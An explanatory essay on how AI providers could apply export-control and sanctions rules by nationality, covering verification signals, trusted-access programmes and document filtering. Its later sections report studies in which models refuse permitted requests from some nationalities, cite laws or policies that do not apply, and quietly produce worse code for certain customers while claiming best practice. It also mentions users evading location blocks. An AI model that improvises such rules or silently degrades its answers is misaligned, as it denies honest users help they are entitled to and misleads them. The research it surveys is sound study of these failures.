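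A phone number shows which country's network issued it. Emigrants often keep their old numbers and visitors buy local SIM cards, so an honest person's number may not match their location or their nationality. Faking a number is cheap because some websites rent them out just long enough to receive a sign-up code.

The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, and usually the bank's country. Cards are harder to fake than phone numbers, since banks normally check a customer's identity before opening an account. But the provider can't see the bank's file on the customer, so a German card shows that the Munich student banks in Germany but doesn't establish the student's nationality. Iran's banks are largely cut off from the international card networks, so the user in Tehran probably can't pay with an Iranian card and may borrow a friend's foreign card or buy access from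 a reseller.

### Employer accounts

A company account is stronger evidence, because the employer has usually seen its workers' documents. But the provider can tell only that someone is using the company's credentials. That person could be any of several hundred engineers with different citizenships, or someone outside the company.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software send requests to a model. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and throughout that time their requests carried a legitimate customer's credentials.

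A sales platform or coding tool may also pass requests to a model automatically, without any employee signing in to the model. So after the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace which foreign staff could reach a restricted model indirectly. Only the company can trace this, because the provider may see a single account for the whole tool.

### What a passport leaves out

An identity document is the hardest of these signals to fake, especially if the provider compares it with a live photograph. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic requires the physical document, rejects photocopies, screenshots and expired IDs, and may also ask for a selfie. This makes it harder to use someone else's passport, but it doesn't stop a verified user from lending out the account afterwards.

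The larger problem is that a genuine passport may not show the fact that determines how the law applies. One example is the Swiss engineer in the table, who is in Tehran on a business trip.

| Who asks | What the passport shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The green-card holder | Iranian citizenship | US permanent residence, which removes the licence requirement |
| The Munich student | Iranian citizenship | Any later permanent residency in Germany, which would replace Iran under the EAR |
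| The Canadian in Toronto | Canadian citizenship and, usually, a birthplace in Iran | Whether the person ever held Iranian citizenship, which counts under the ITAR |
| The user in Tehran | Swiss citizenship | That the person is in Iran |

A passport also shows only the citizenship of the country that issued it. Someone with Canadian and Chinese passports can choose which one to present. Anthropic accepts driver's licences too, and an ordinary US licence usually doesn't show citizenship.

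US immigration records would show the green-card holder's status. Government agencies can look up a person's status in the federal SAVE system, and employers can confirm a new hire's right to work through E-Verify. Neither system is open to a company that wants to check its customers, so a provider would have to ask to see the green card. Refugees and asylees, who are also US persons, carry a wider variety of papers that an automated check may not recognise.

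No American record would reliably show whether the Canadian was once an Iranian citizen. There is no international register of former citizenships, so the provider would have to ask the Canadian and again rely on a self-report.

### Precision and recall in an invented example

A hypothetical service has a million users, including 2,000 honest citizens of a restricted country, 500 of whom hold green cards. Another ten citizens of that country, none with a green card, will lie to obtain controlled information.

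Under the first rule, the model asks all users for their nationality and refuses anyone who names the restricted country. It refuses the 2,000 honest citizens and none of the ten.

The second rule requires a passport and refuses the same 2,000 people, plus four of the ten who have no other document to show. The other six get through with a forgery, a second passport or someone else's account. A third rule also accepts green cards as proof of status, which lets through 500 of the honest citizens.

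Two measures describe how well each rule finds the ten:

- Precision is the share of refused people who were trying to obtain controlled information.
- Recall is the share of people trying to obtain it whom the rule refused.

| Rule | Honest citizens refused | Liars refused | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for nationality | 2,000 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Check passports | 2,000 | 4 of 10 | 4 / 2,004 = 0.2% | 40% |
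| Check passports and green cards | 1,500 | 4 of 10 | 4 / 1,504 = 0.3% | 40% |

Document checks improve on the question because they stop four people it misses. Precision stays very low because honest citizens greatly outnumber the others. Even a check that caught all ten would have a precision of only 10 / 1,510, or 0.7 percent.

The results differ greatly if the aim is legal compliance, because controlled information needs a licence whether or not the recipient is honest. The rule should then identify 1,510 people: the 1,500 honest citizens without green cards and the ten liars. Asking for nationality identifies the 1,500 but wrongly includes the 500 green-card holders, giving 75 percent precision and about 99 percent recall. Checking passports and green cards raises precision to 100 percent and recall to 99.6 percent. A provider could therefore apply the law correctly to nearly everyone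 by asking the right questions, yet stop none of the ten liars.

Those higher scores apply only to requests for controlled information. If the service closed the accounts of all 1,500 honest citizens, it would also deny them textbook explanations that export law allows.

Checking everyone's documents can also shut out people the rule isn't meant to exclude. If 1 percent of the other 997,990 users can't complete the check because they lack a valid document or the camera fails, nearly 10,000 of them lose access.

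### Where users are and who owns the company

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to list citizenship as a criterion in their published access rules. Their most widely applied restrictions depend on location. Someone who opens an account in a supported country may lose access when they travel to an unsupported one, according to OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT*. The error can continue after they return home, and OpenAI first suggests clearing the browser's cookies. This resembles Slack's mistake with travellers, but it affects only a login, not the whole account.

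An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed signing up from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. The Swiss engineer could break that rule by signing up in Tehran, but an Iranian citizen who signed up in Munich would not.

Determined users get around location blocks. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reports five cases in which people evaded regional controls and disguised the purpose of biological research. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes six cases of people using Claude to write weapons software, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These are only the cases Anthropic found and chose to publish, so they don't show how many people the blocks stopped or how many others got through.

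Anthropic's September 2025 ownership rule addresses a different gap, which is access through foreign subsidiaries. RTÉ reported at the time that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were already unable to use Anthropic's commercial services, but that some had gained access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate and whatever their staff want.

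This reasoning supports judging the company rather than the user's nationality, but that rule can be hard to apply. To verify a business, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, which identify the company but don't necessarily reveal who owns it through a chain of holding companies.

Identity checks come closer to establishing nationality because a passport shows it. Anthropic began asking some users for ID in April 2026, and says it uses the data only to confirm who they are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. It accepts documents from "most countries". When OpenAI introduced checks for developer organisations in 2025, it asked for an ID from a supported country. That requirement depends on which government issued the document, so the green-card holder might fail with an Iranian passport and pass with an Ohio driver's licence.

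### Trusted-access programmes

Both companies use stricter checks for models or settings that could do more harm. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets approved security professionals use models, including the Mythos models, with fewer blocks on cybersecurity work. It has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and is open to individuals and organisations.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems to test them. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
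- Specialized Access covers testing of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

An individual can qualify for the first tier with a photo ID and a description of their security work, and there is no published nationality condition. Verified independent researchers can therefore use successors to one of the two models that the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using in June.

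Some of the programme's other criteria do depend on countries. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that its access could be diverted or that someone could compel it to share that access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Both an applicant in Shanghai and an American contractor could fail these tests.

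OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. OpenAI judges applications by identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key. The process includes know-your-customer identity checks like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

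For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Request access* sets tighter conditions for GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life scientists. The institution must control insider risks, name someone responsible for safety and limit access to people with an approved need. The applicant must then pass a government ID check.

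The Decoder reported that OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind only for qualified business customers in the United States. By June, eligible organisations worldwide could use it, according to *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026). The academic plan still covers only laboratories at US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Because eligibility for that plan depends on where the institution is, an Iranian researcher in a Boston university laboratory could qualify while an American at Oxford could not.

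Anthropic's programme for biology is newer and has enrolled its first participants. The company's Fable models still block professional biology and drug-development questions, and it is working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models.

Because the government has a role in some of these reviews, they could involve criteria that neither company publishes, and applicants might not find out about them. If Daybreak's verification finds an individual ineligible, OpenAI tells them that its support staff cannot override the decision or give details about the checks behind it.

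### Separate services for people already checked

The R Street Institute, a US think tank, argued that the June order made compliance "completely impossible" because a provider cannot use location to exclude a foreign-born engineer in its own San Francisco office. The argument is sound for a public service that knows a user only by an email address. It is weaker for the engineer, whose employer has seen identity papers and can change their account permissions. Birthplace is also the wrong test of nationality, since a foreign-born engineer may be a US citizen.

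Cloud companies already run separate services for customers with controlled information. Amazon's GovCloud, for example, has its own data centres in the United States, and Amazon lets only US citizens administer them. Whoever opens an account must be a US person, and the customer decides which of its own staff may use the account. A provider can run a model inside such an environment. This limits who can get controlled information from the model, and it also keeps the information that users upload, such as an engineer's drawings, from the provider's foreign staff.

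A service limited to US persons still depends on its operator writing the entry rule correctly. If the operator misread "US person" as "US citizen", as Clifford Chance and Honda Aircraft did when hiring, the service would consistently exclude green-card holders.

A closed service also does not have to sort people by nationality. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that American AI companies can protect national security by vetting staff according to risk while continuing to recruit researchers from abroad. An employer can do this because it can interview people and check references, and a company's access system can record the result. Companies would still need an export licence where the law requires one.

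### Filtering documents before the model sees them

Within one company, foreign and American staff can share an assistant if the software controls which documents each person can reach. For the turbine manufacturer, the system could work as follows:

1. The export control officer checks each employee's papers. The record says either "US person" or which countries count for that employee under the EAR and, separately, under the ITAR.
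2. A specialist classifies each document and labels it with its control list entry and any licences that cover it. Documents without a label stay out of the system.
3. The employee signs in, and the company's identity system sends the verified status to the assistant. Typing "I'm a US citizen" into the chat has no effect.
4. When the employee asks a question, the software compares the status with the labels and searches only the documents that the employee may read.
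5. The model receives the question and the permitted passages, and writes an answer.
6. The software gives the answer the strictest label found among its sources, and logs who received it.

Suppose three engineers in the Ohio office ask how the company spaces the cooling holes in its hottest blades. The company has a published paper, unpublished data for an airliner blade under entry 9E003, and ITAR data for a fighter blade. The model can use all three sources to answer a green-card holder. A Canadian on a work visa who was once an Iranian citizen gets the paper and the airliner data, because the EAR counts only the Canadian citizenship. An Iranian on a work visa gets only the paper unless the company has obtained a licence. The model answers all three engineers without being given their nationalities.

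The fourth step has to come before the fifth. If the software gave the model every document and told it to hide some of them, one mistake or clever prompt could reveal the fighter data. Similarly, an AI agent that searches company files for an employee should work with that employee's permissions, because an agent with an administrator's access could fetch any file.

Providers already sell some of the necessary controls. Administrators of Anthropic's enterprise accounts can assign its cyber programme to particular roles, and OpenAI advises companies to leave Daybreak off by default and turn it on only for the intended role. A company could manage a "US person" role in much the same way, but it would also need to guard against stolen credentials. For Defense Access, Anthropic currently accepts API keys only if they expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting even those on 15 December.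 A seven-day limit would probably have interrupted the criminals who used a stolen key for three weeks.

Filtering the documents leaves some risks. The model may produce controlled information from its training, or work out a new design from published papers. An employee may paste restricted text into a shared conversation. An engineer may use the assistant while abroad, which can turn a permitted answer into an export, so the software should check the user's location as well as their status.

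That leaves the model with a fairly small job. It can keep to the passages it receives, cite them so that others can check the answer, and tell the employee whom to ask about missing documents. If it starts to calculate a design that is not in its sources, it can flag the result for review. A separate classifier could also check the answer against the employee's verified status. The model would still have to recognise risky technical content, which is difficult, but it would not have to guess who was asking.

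### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks create records that criminals and governments may want. Persona, the company that checks IDs for Anthropic, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when reviewing an appeal. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the process also collects biometric templates of facial geometry. TechRadar reported that some users worried the companies would store their data and use it for other purposes, which Anthropic denies doing.

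Keeping the images off Anthropic's systems reduces the damage from a breach there, but it makes Persona a more attractive target. Attackers value such collections. In its account of misuse, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, as well as surveillance systems for identifying dissidents. An Iranian dissident could reasonably fear a record that links a passport to questions put to a model, even if the provider never intends to share it.

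Document rules also exclude people for reasons unrelated to risk. Anthropic does not accept expired documents, temporary paper documents or digital driver's licences, and a refugee may be unable to renew a passport from the government they fled.

Verification can also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI removed some people's Daybreak access because of a fault in its verification process, then required them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the ID check and still being refused. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi reported that checks of a national ID and passport kept failing. Another user in that discussion had trouble on Windows and Android but succeeded on an Apple device, so a software fault is a plausible explanation. These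 are individual complaints, and neither shows that nationality played a part.

A provider can reduce these problems by checking only the people who ask for a restricted service. It can also keep just the result of the check, such as "US person, verified", and delete the document. If 5,000 of the million users in the earlier example needed such a service, the same 1 percent failure rate would affect 50 people. They could still use the ordinary model while they fixed the problem with their documents.

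## What happens when a model improvises a nationality rule

A model with no instructions about nationality may still improvise a rule and apply it based on what users mention about themselves. No published study appears to have tested whether models do this with export controls, but researchers have found that some models treat people differently after learning where they come from.

### Science questions after a short biography

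The closest experiment is by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They placed a short first-person biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions. They gave the questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B, and ran every experiment four times. They told the models to choose one of the answers and said nothing about the biography. If a model endorsed none of the choices, they counted its response as a refusal.

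| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude refused less educated foreign users about three times as often as users with no biography. The other two models refused no group more often than they refused users with no biography. Claude's refusal rate differed little between well-educated foreign and American users, and it was no different for Americans with less education. Some of the less educated foreign users also wrote in broken English, so it is impossible to tell from the refusal rates how much origin, education and language each mattered.

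The accuracy scores come closer to isolating the effect of origin. For one comparison, the team took biographies that real doctoral students had posted online and changed the names, countries and universities. On the science questions, Claude scored about 95 percent for the American and Chinese students, but 92.9 percent for the Iranian man and 91.3 percent for the Iranian woman. For less educated users, it scored about 92 percent for Americans, 84 percent for Chinese users and 80 percent for Iranians. The team had asked GPT-4 to make those biographies sound realistic for each country, so they may differ in their English as well as in origin.

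Export law doesn't explain this pattern. The ITAR's policy of refusal covers China as well as Iran, yet Claude did about as well for the Chinese doctoral students as for the Americans. The questions were also at school-exam level, and answering them doesn't require an export licence.

Claude withheld some subjects, including nuclear power, weapons, drugs, reproductive anatomy and the 9/11 attacks, from less educated users whose biographies described them as Iranian or Russian. An appendix to the 2024 version of the paper by Poole-Dayan and colleagues gives examples. One question asked which radioactive process nuclear power plants and one type of nuclear bomb use. Claude replied that providing such information would be "illegal and unethical", although it answered correctly for the other users and without a biography. The appendix lists this user as Iranian, but another refusal there mentions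 the user's "Russian village", so the labels may be unreliable.

That reply is close to an improvised rule, since the model told a user that the law forbade an answer found in ordinary textbooks. But this is one example, and the reply named no law. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026, according to MIT News, but its models date from 2024. It shows that a model can treat users this way, but not that current models do.

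### Other tests of stated and inferred identity

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, also responded differently depending on details about the user. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) opened each conversation with an invented user's introduction and then made a sensitive request. Across more than 225,000 requests, the model refused to give censored or illegal information more often to women than to men, and more often to Asian-Americans than to other ethnic groups. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of most other teams.

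The result for Asian-Americans is the most relevant because their introductions consistently named the country their family came from, while the Black and White introductions often didn't. But each group had only five introductions. Refusals of censored information also differed significantly when the team compared two sets of introductions written for the same ethnic group, so part of the ethnic gap may come from the particular introductions. The team also kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others, which makes the refusal rates higher than ordinary users would see.

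Newer models may be less sensitive to personas. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas on 16 models and found that personas affected refusals less as models became more capable. The choice of model also had a large effect. This is encouraging, but the personas varied by gender, race, religion and disability rather than nationality. The tasks were also very different from giving engineering advice: models judged whether text was polite or offensive and whether one sentence followed from another.

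Two other studies varied the nationality of the people a prompt was about. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o refused prompts about Chinese people and Iranians at some of the highest rates, while every model refused prompts about Americans, Canadians and the French at some of the lowest. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Kashif, Sadek and colleagues asked three small models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. The other two models refused none. A model might decline to discuss a group to avoid insulting it, so neither study shows how a model would treat an Iranian who asks about turbine blades.

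A model may change its answers based on a user's origin even when the user hasn't stated it. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and models. The questions covered medicine, legal rights, government benefits, politics and salaries, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B still changed their answers with the user's background. Region of birth and region of residence were among the strongest influences, and for some groups the answers changed on at least half of the questions in a subject.

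A shift here means a statistically significant change, which may be small. For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of each answer, so a model could shift without changing its answer. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain. People from different regions may have differed in what they talked about as well as how. Still, the study suggests that the Munich student could get a different answer without mentioning Iran.

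### Refusals that cite a law or a policy

The best recent evidence that models apply rules nobody gave them comes from tests involving political speech. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 34 percent of requests about places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, such as Thailand and China, and 14 percent of requests about places that don't.

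Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer criticising the King of Thailand, citing the country's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarch. The request came from Australia and went to servers mainly in the United States. Llama 4 Maverick refused to make a flyer about Xi Jinping partly because such material can be illegal in China.

Other refusals cited policies that the Oversight Board could not find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". It then produced all five flyers the testers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. If a model were improvising a rule, an outside observer would see this pattern of a general rule applied only to some people.

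The Board warns that a model's stated reason for refusing is not a reliable account of the actual cause. Gemini may have mentioned Thai law even if that law didn't cause the refusal. The tests also varied the subject of the request but never the user's nationality. But they involved fairly recent models, and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the flyers or poems, so developers can evidently avoid this behaviour.

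### A test that nobody appears to have published

To test a model directly on export controls, researchers would ask it the same technical question many times and change only what the user says about themselves. An export lawyer would first write down the correct legal result for each version.

Researchers could start with 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, a textbook can answer one question, while a good answer to the other would contain controlled information. Because a successful answer to the second could itself be controlled, US persons in the United States would have to run that half and keep the results private. Before each question, the user would make one of eight statements:

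- nothing about themselves;
- an irrelevant fact, such as being left-handed;
- that they are American;
- that they are Norwegian;
- that they are Iranian;
- that they are Iranian and hold a green card;
- that they are Canadian and were born in Iran;
- that they are Swiss and in Tehran this week.

Including the irrelevant fact shows whether any personal remark changes the answer, as a biography sometimes did for Llama 3. Including the Norwegian shows whether the model reacts to foreigners in general or to Iranians in particular. Researchers could also move the statement from the question to an earlier message or a stored memory, as with the Canadian's remark about Isfahan.

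*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) offers a good template for the procedure. It uses 47 sets of three biology prompts that keep the task the same and change only the danger of the protein involved. The researchers gave every prompt five times to each of 19 models. Refusal rates on these identical prompts ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. Half of the 18 leading models also hedged but still helped with some of the most dangerous prompts, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

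Graders in the new test should therefore record whether an answer is full, openly partial, weaker than it should be, a refusal or a request for more information. They should not see what the user said. They also need to count refusals carefully. Kashif and colleagues found that many audits discard refusals before looking for bias. In their own data, the original filter missed 20 refusals because "can't" was written with a curly apostrophe. Without a correction, the measured ratio of North Korean to American refusals on one set of prompts would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

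With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the refusal rates of two groups, the number of answers needed from each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The test needs about 195 answers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as Claude 3 Opus showed, 3.6 against 10.9 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rates were 1 and 2 percent, it would need about 2,300. With 100 questions of each type and five attempts at each, the test would have 500 answers for each statement, enough to detect the large gap but not the small one. Both requirements are somewhat higher in practice, because five answers to the same question tend to resemble each other.

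The results should give separate figures for unrestricted information that a model withheld and controlled information that it released without a required licence, because a single score would hide which error the model made. *EADC* (2026), a benchmark of 4,435 compliance questions, combines its two measures into one score, with 60 percent of the weight on what an answer must include and 40 percent on what it must leave out.

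For the textbook questions, any gap between the answers given to the Iranian and the Norwegian is an error, because neither the EAR nor the ITAR restricts the information. The controlled questions are harder to score. A model that refuses everyone shows no gap, but it wrongly turns away the green-card holder, who needs no licence. A model that believes everything users say about their status could match the lawyer's answer key perfectly and still fail with real users who lie. The test can't measure that failure, because a false statement can be worded exactly like a true one.

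Finally, the researchers should ask each model, in a fresh conversation, how the law applies to each case. If a model explains the law correctly but still refuses the green-card holder, its refusal does not come from ignorance of the law.

### How a nationality and a topic could produce a refusal

No experiment has isolated the cause, so this explanation is inferred. A language model learns which words tend to occur together. "Iranian", "turbine" and "export licence" appear together in indictments, press releases and compliance courses, usually because somebody broke a rule or might break one. Press releases don't cover an Iranian student asking about heat transfer and getting an ordinary answer. When a user mentions both Iran and turbine blades, text about violations may therefore be more likely to influence the reply.

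The warnings also tend to be more memorable than the exceptions. An article on biology in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that even informal discussions with foreign nationals about weaponising anthrax could need government authorisation. The next paragraph explains that the rules exclude published information. A model that reproduces the warning without the exception is using only the part of the rule that leads to a refusal.

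Some related experiments fit this account. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), researchers added a line about a supreme court to prompts from a standard test of excessive refusal. For prompts about violence, refusals by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15 to 40 percent in French and from 13 to 54 percent in German. Qwen 3, another small model, refused almost nothing with or without the added line. So a legal setting alone can make some models more cautious. A nationality might suggest a legal setting to a model even when nobody mentions the law, but this is a guess.

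Wording affects larger models' responses too. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and none in Swahili, which suggests that it was reacting to particular English phrases rather than their meaning. In the Liverpool study of export screening, two models classified one project's technology differently depending on the foreign partner's country.

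Another plausible explanation is that the model may have learned to be careful about weapons with users who seem risky, and then added a legal reason because refusals often contain one. Giving the model the correct regulation could help if it has misremembered the law, but would do little if the law was never the reason for the refusal. The proposed test includes the separate legal question to distinguish these cases.

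### The four users under an improvised rule

Suppose a model follows the rule "Iranians may not receive jet-engine technology", and the four users each ask it for a textbook explanation of blade cooling. No study has tested these cases, so the table only illustrates what the rule would do.

| Who asks | What the model sees | Result | Legal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The green-card holder | "I'm Iranian and I'm stuck on my thesis" | Refusal | Treats published information as controlled; treats a permanent resident as a foreign person |
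| The Munich student | The question in German, then again with a remark about being Iranian | An answer, then a refusal | Treats published information as controlled, but only after the remark |
| The Canadian in Toronto | The question, plus a stored note about a childhood in Isfahan | Refusal | Treats published information as controlled; mistakes a childhood home for citizenship |
| The Tehran user | Only the question | An answer | Skips the sanctions check, which depends on location |

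The model refuses three people who may legally receive the explanation. It fully answers the only user whose request needs a separate legal check, because a VPN hides that user's location and the message doesn't mention Iran.

If the users ask for unpublished data on an airliner's blade instead, the rule gets one result right, refusing the Munich student, but for the wrong reason. The student needs a licence because the data is going to Germany. A German classmate would need one too, but the model would give the classmate the data. It would also still send the data to Tehran and refuse the green-card holder and the Canadian, who need no licence.

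An employer who misread the ITAR in a job posting made the same mistake for every applicant, so an official could find the posting and have it corrected. A model that improvises a nationality rule may make that mistake in one conversation and not the next, and there is no written rule for anyone to find.

### Who loses, and who gets through

An improvised nationality rule mostly burdens honest users, as did the question about nationality from the invented service in the previous section. The improvised rule is even easier to avoid, because nobody asks users for their nationality. Someone collecting data for a foreign military can avoid it without lying by not mentioning their nationality, so the rule affects only honest citizens who happen to mention theirs.

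Persistence also helps. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on another. In the Oversight Board tests, Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five identical requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping. If a model refuses with probability *r* each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in *k* attempts is

1 − *r*ᵏ

If a model refuses a question 60 percent of the time, someone who asks five times has a 92 percent chance of getting an answer. Even if it refuses 80 percent of the time, the chance is 67 percent. Someone collecting engine data will try again, while a student who believes that the law forbids the answer may stop after the first refusal. The student may also stop looking in the library, where the same explanation is freely available. That last step is speculation, but a confident legal claim from a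 model seems more likely to end the student's search than a plain refusal.

Users can tell that something has gone wrong when a model refuses, but a model could instead give a worse answer without saying so. The security company CrowdStrike describes an example in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and changed only the description of who the code was for. The code had security flaws 19 percent of the time when there was no description, and severe flaws 27.2 percent of the time when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

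In one case, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's model to write payment code for a financial institution in Tibet. The code had serious security holes and did not run properly, but the model asserted that it followed PayPal's best practices. When the prompt left out the description of the customer, the model's code for the same task was secure. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that political training may have given certain words negative associations that then spread to unrelated work. Although another AI model graded most of the code, and the trigger was a customer's location or identity rather than the user's nationality, the study shows that an irrelevant detail can lower the quality of technical work without warning.

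A weakened answer about turbine blades might leave out a correction factor or recommend an outdated method. The green-card holder would see one plausible answer, have nothing to compare it with, and so have no grounds for a complaint. The flaw may be discovered only when the thesis examiner finds it or the calculations don't match the experiment. Kashif and colleagues describe the same difficulty for automated graders, which can't detect that a model treats one nationality worse than another if they read one response at a time.

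People who notice the pattern have a good reason to say less about themselves. No study appears to have measured whether users of AI models do this, but they could easily learn to after one refusal. The Canadian could delete the memory about Isfahan, and the green-card holder could stop mentioning Iran. Both would then lose help that depends on context, such as an explanation in Persian or advice on which engineering journals accept papers from a particular country. The model would also have even less information about honest users, so the nationalities users still disclose would be a still poorer guide to risk.

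### When a stated identity is evidence of intent

There is a reasonable case for models paying attention to what users say about themselves. A human engineer would think twice if a stranger asked for fighter-engine data and mentioned working for Russian military intelligence. Models should be at least as good as people at noticing such a remark, and it would be foolish to ignore it because it concerns identity.

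How much a remark should matter depends on how much more often people with harmful aims would make it. In terms of odds:

odds after the remark = odds before × (how often harmful users say it / how often other users say it)

Suppose one person in 100,000 who asks about blade cooling is working for a foreign weapons programme. If such agents were ten times as likely as other users to mention being Iranian, a user who mentioned it would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being an agent. But an agent collecting engine data has a strong reason to hide that nationality, and a student does not. Agents could therefore be less likely than others to mention it, in which case a user who does is slightly less likely to be an agent than one who says nothing. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the agent's reason to hide very likely makes the remark weaker evidence of being an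 agent.

Statements about purpose or employer are much better evidence of likely harm, because few students would say that the blade is for a cruise missile or that an embargoed country's military has hired them. Such facts also matter under export law, just as a remark like "I'm in Tehran" matters under sanctions law. A user who asks for help getting around export controls has stated the intention outright.

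Nationality should affect the answer when the user asks about it. If the Canadian asks whether an American employer needs a licence to share drawings, the model can't answer without discussing current and past citizenships. It should ask for the missing facts, explain the law and suggest checking with the employer's export control officer.

A model should treat an Iranian's request as it would the same request from an American. If it would refuse an American who wanted blade data for a home-made missile, it should refuse an Iranian too, because the purpose alone is enough to decide both cases. If it would help an American with a thesis on heat transfer, learning that the user is Iranian gives it almost no further evidence about intent. Whether the Iranian needs a licence for controlled information is a separate question of legal status.

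## Whether models should enforce these restrictions

The companies that train models have answered part of this question in the documents where they set out how the models should treat the law and their users.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 edition of its behaviour guidelines, the *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models to operate within "applicable legal constraints" and adds that these may depend on where the developer and the user are located. This guidance mentions location but not nationality, so a model would have to work out for itself that US rules on foreign persons are among the applicable laws and that they cover the question it has received.

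Under another clause, on fairness, models that help users make decisions should not discriminate by "demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or the context requires it. In OpenAI's example, a model should give identical proofs the same grade whether the student is called Mike or Maria. Its example of a permitted distinction is an age limit on a service. Nationality is plainly a demographic detail, though OpenAI doesn't list it. The clause is mainly about decisions like grading, so applying it to how well a model answers an Iranian's own question takes a further inference.

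OpenAI gave the fairness clause its highest level of authority and put the clause on obeying the law one level lower. This ranking does little to settle whether a model should refuse, because the fairness clause allows unequal treatment when the law requires it. Refusing to answer the Munich student is allowed if export law bars the answer, but it is discrimination if the model has misread the law. The model therefore has to get the law right to know which clause it is following.

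The 2025 edition's guidance on unverified claims told models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It didn't address asking users about their legal status, such as whether they have a green card. It also let OpenAI send the model instructions that vary with a user's characteristics, again with age as the example. OpenAI could use the same method to tell the model that a user is a verified "US person".

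Much of this probably still applies. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 update with the previous text and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. However, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of the law when it explains the purpose of its top-level rules, which favours enforcement. It also added several pages on using context, which tell models not to overgeneralise from a user's history. A model would be overgeneralising if it treated the Canadian as an Iranian citizen because the user's history mentioned a childhood in Isfahan.

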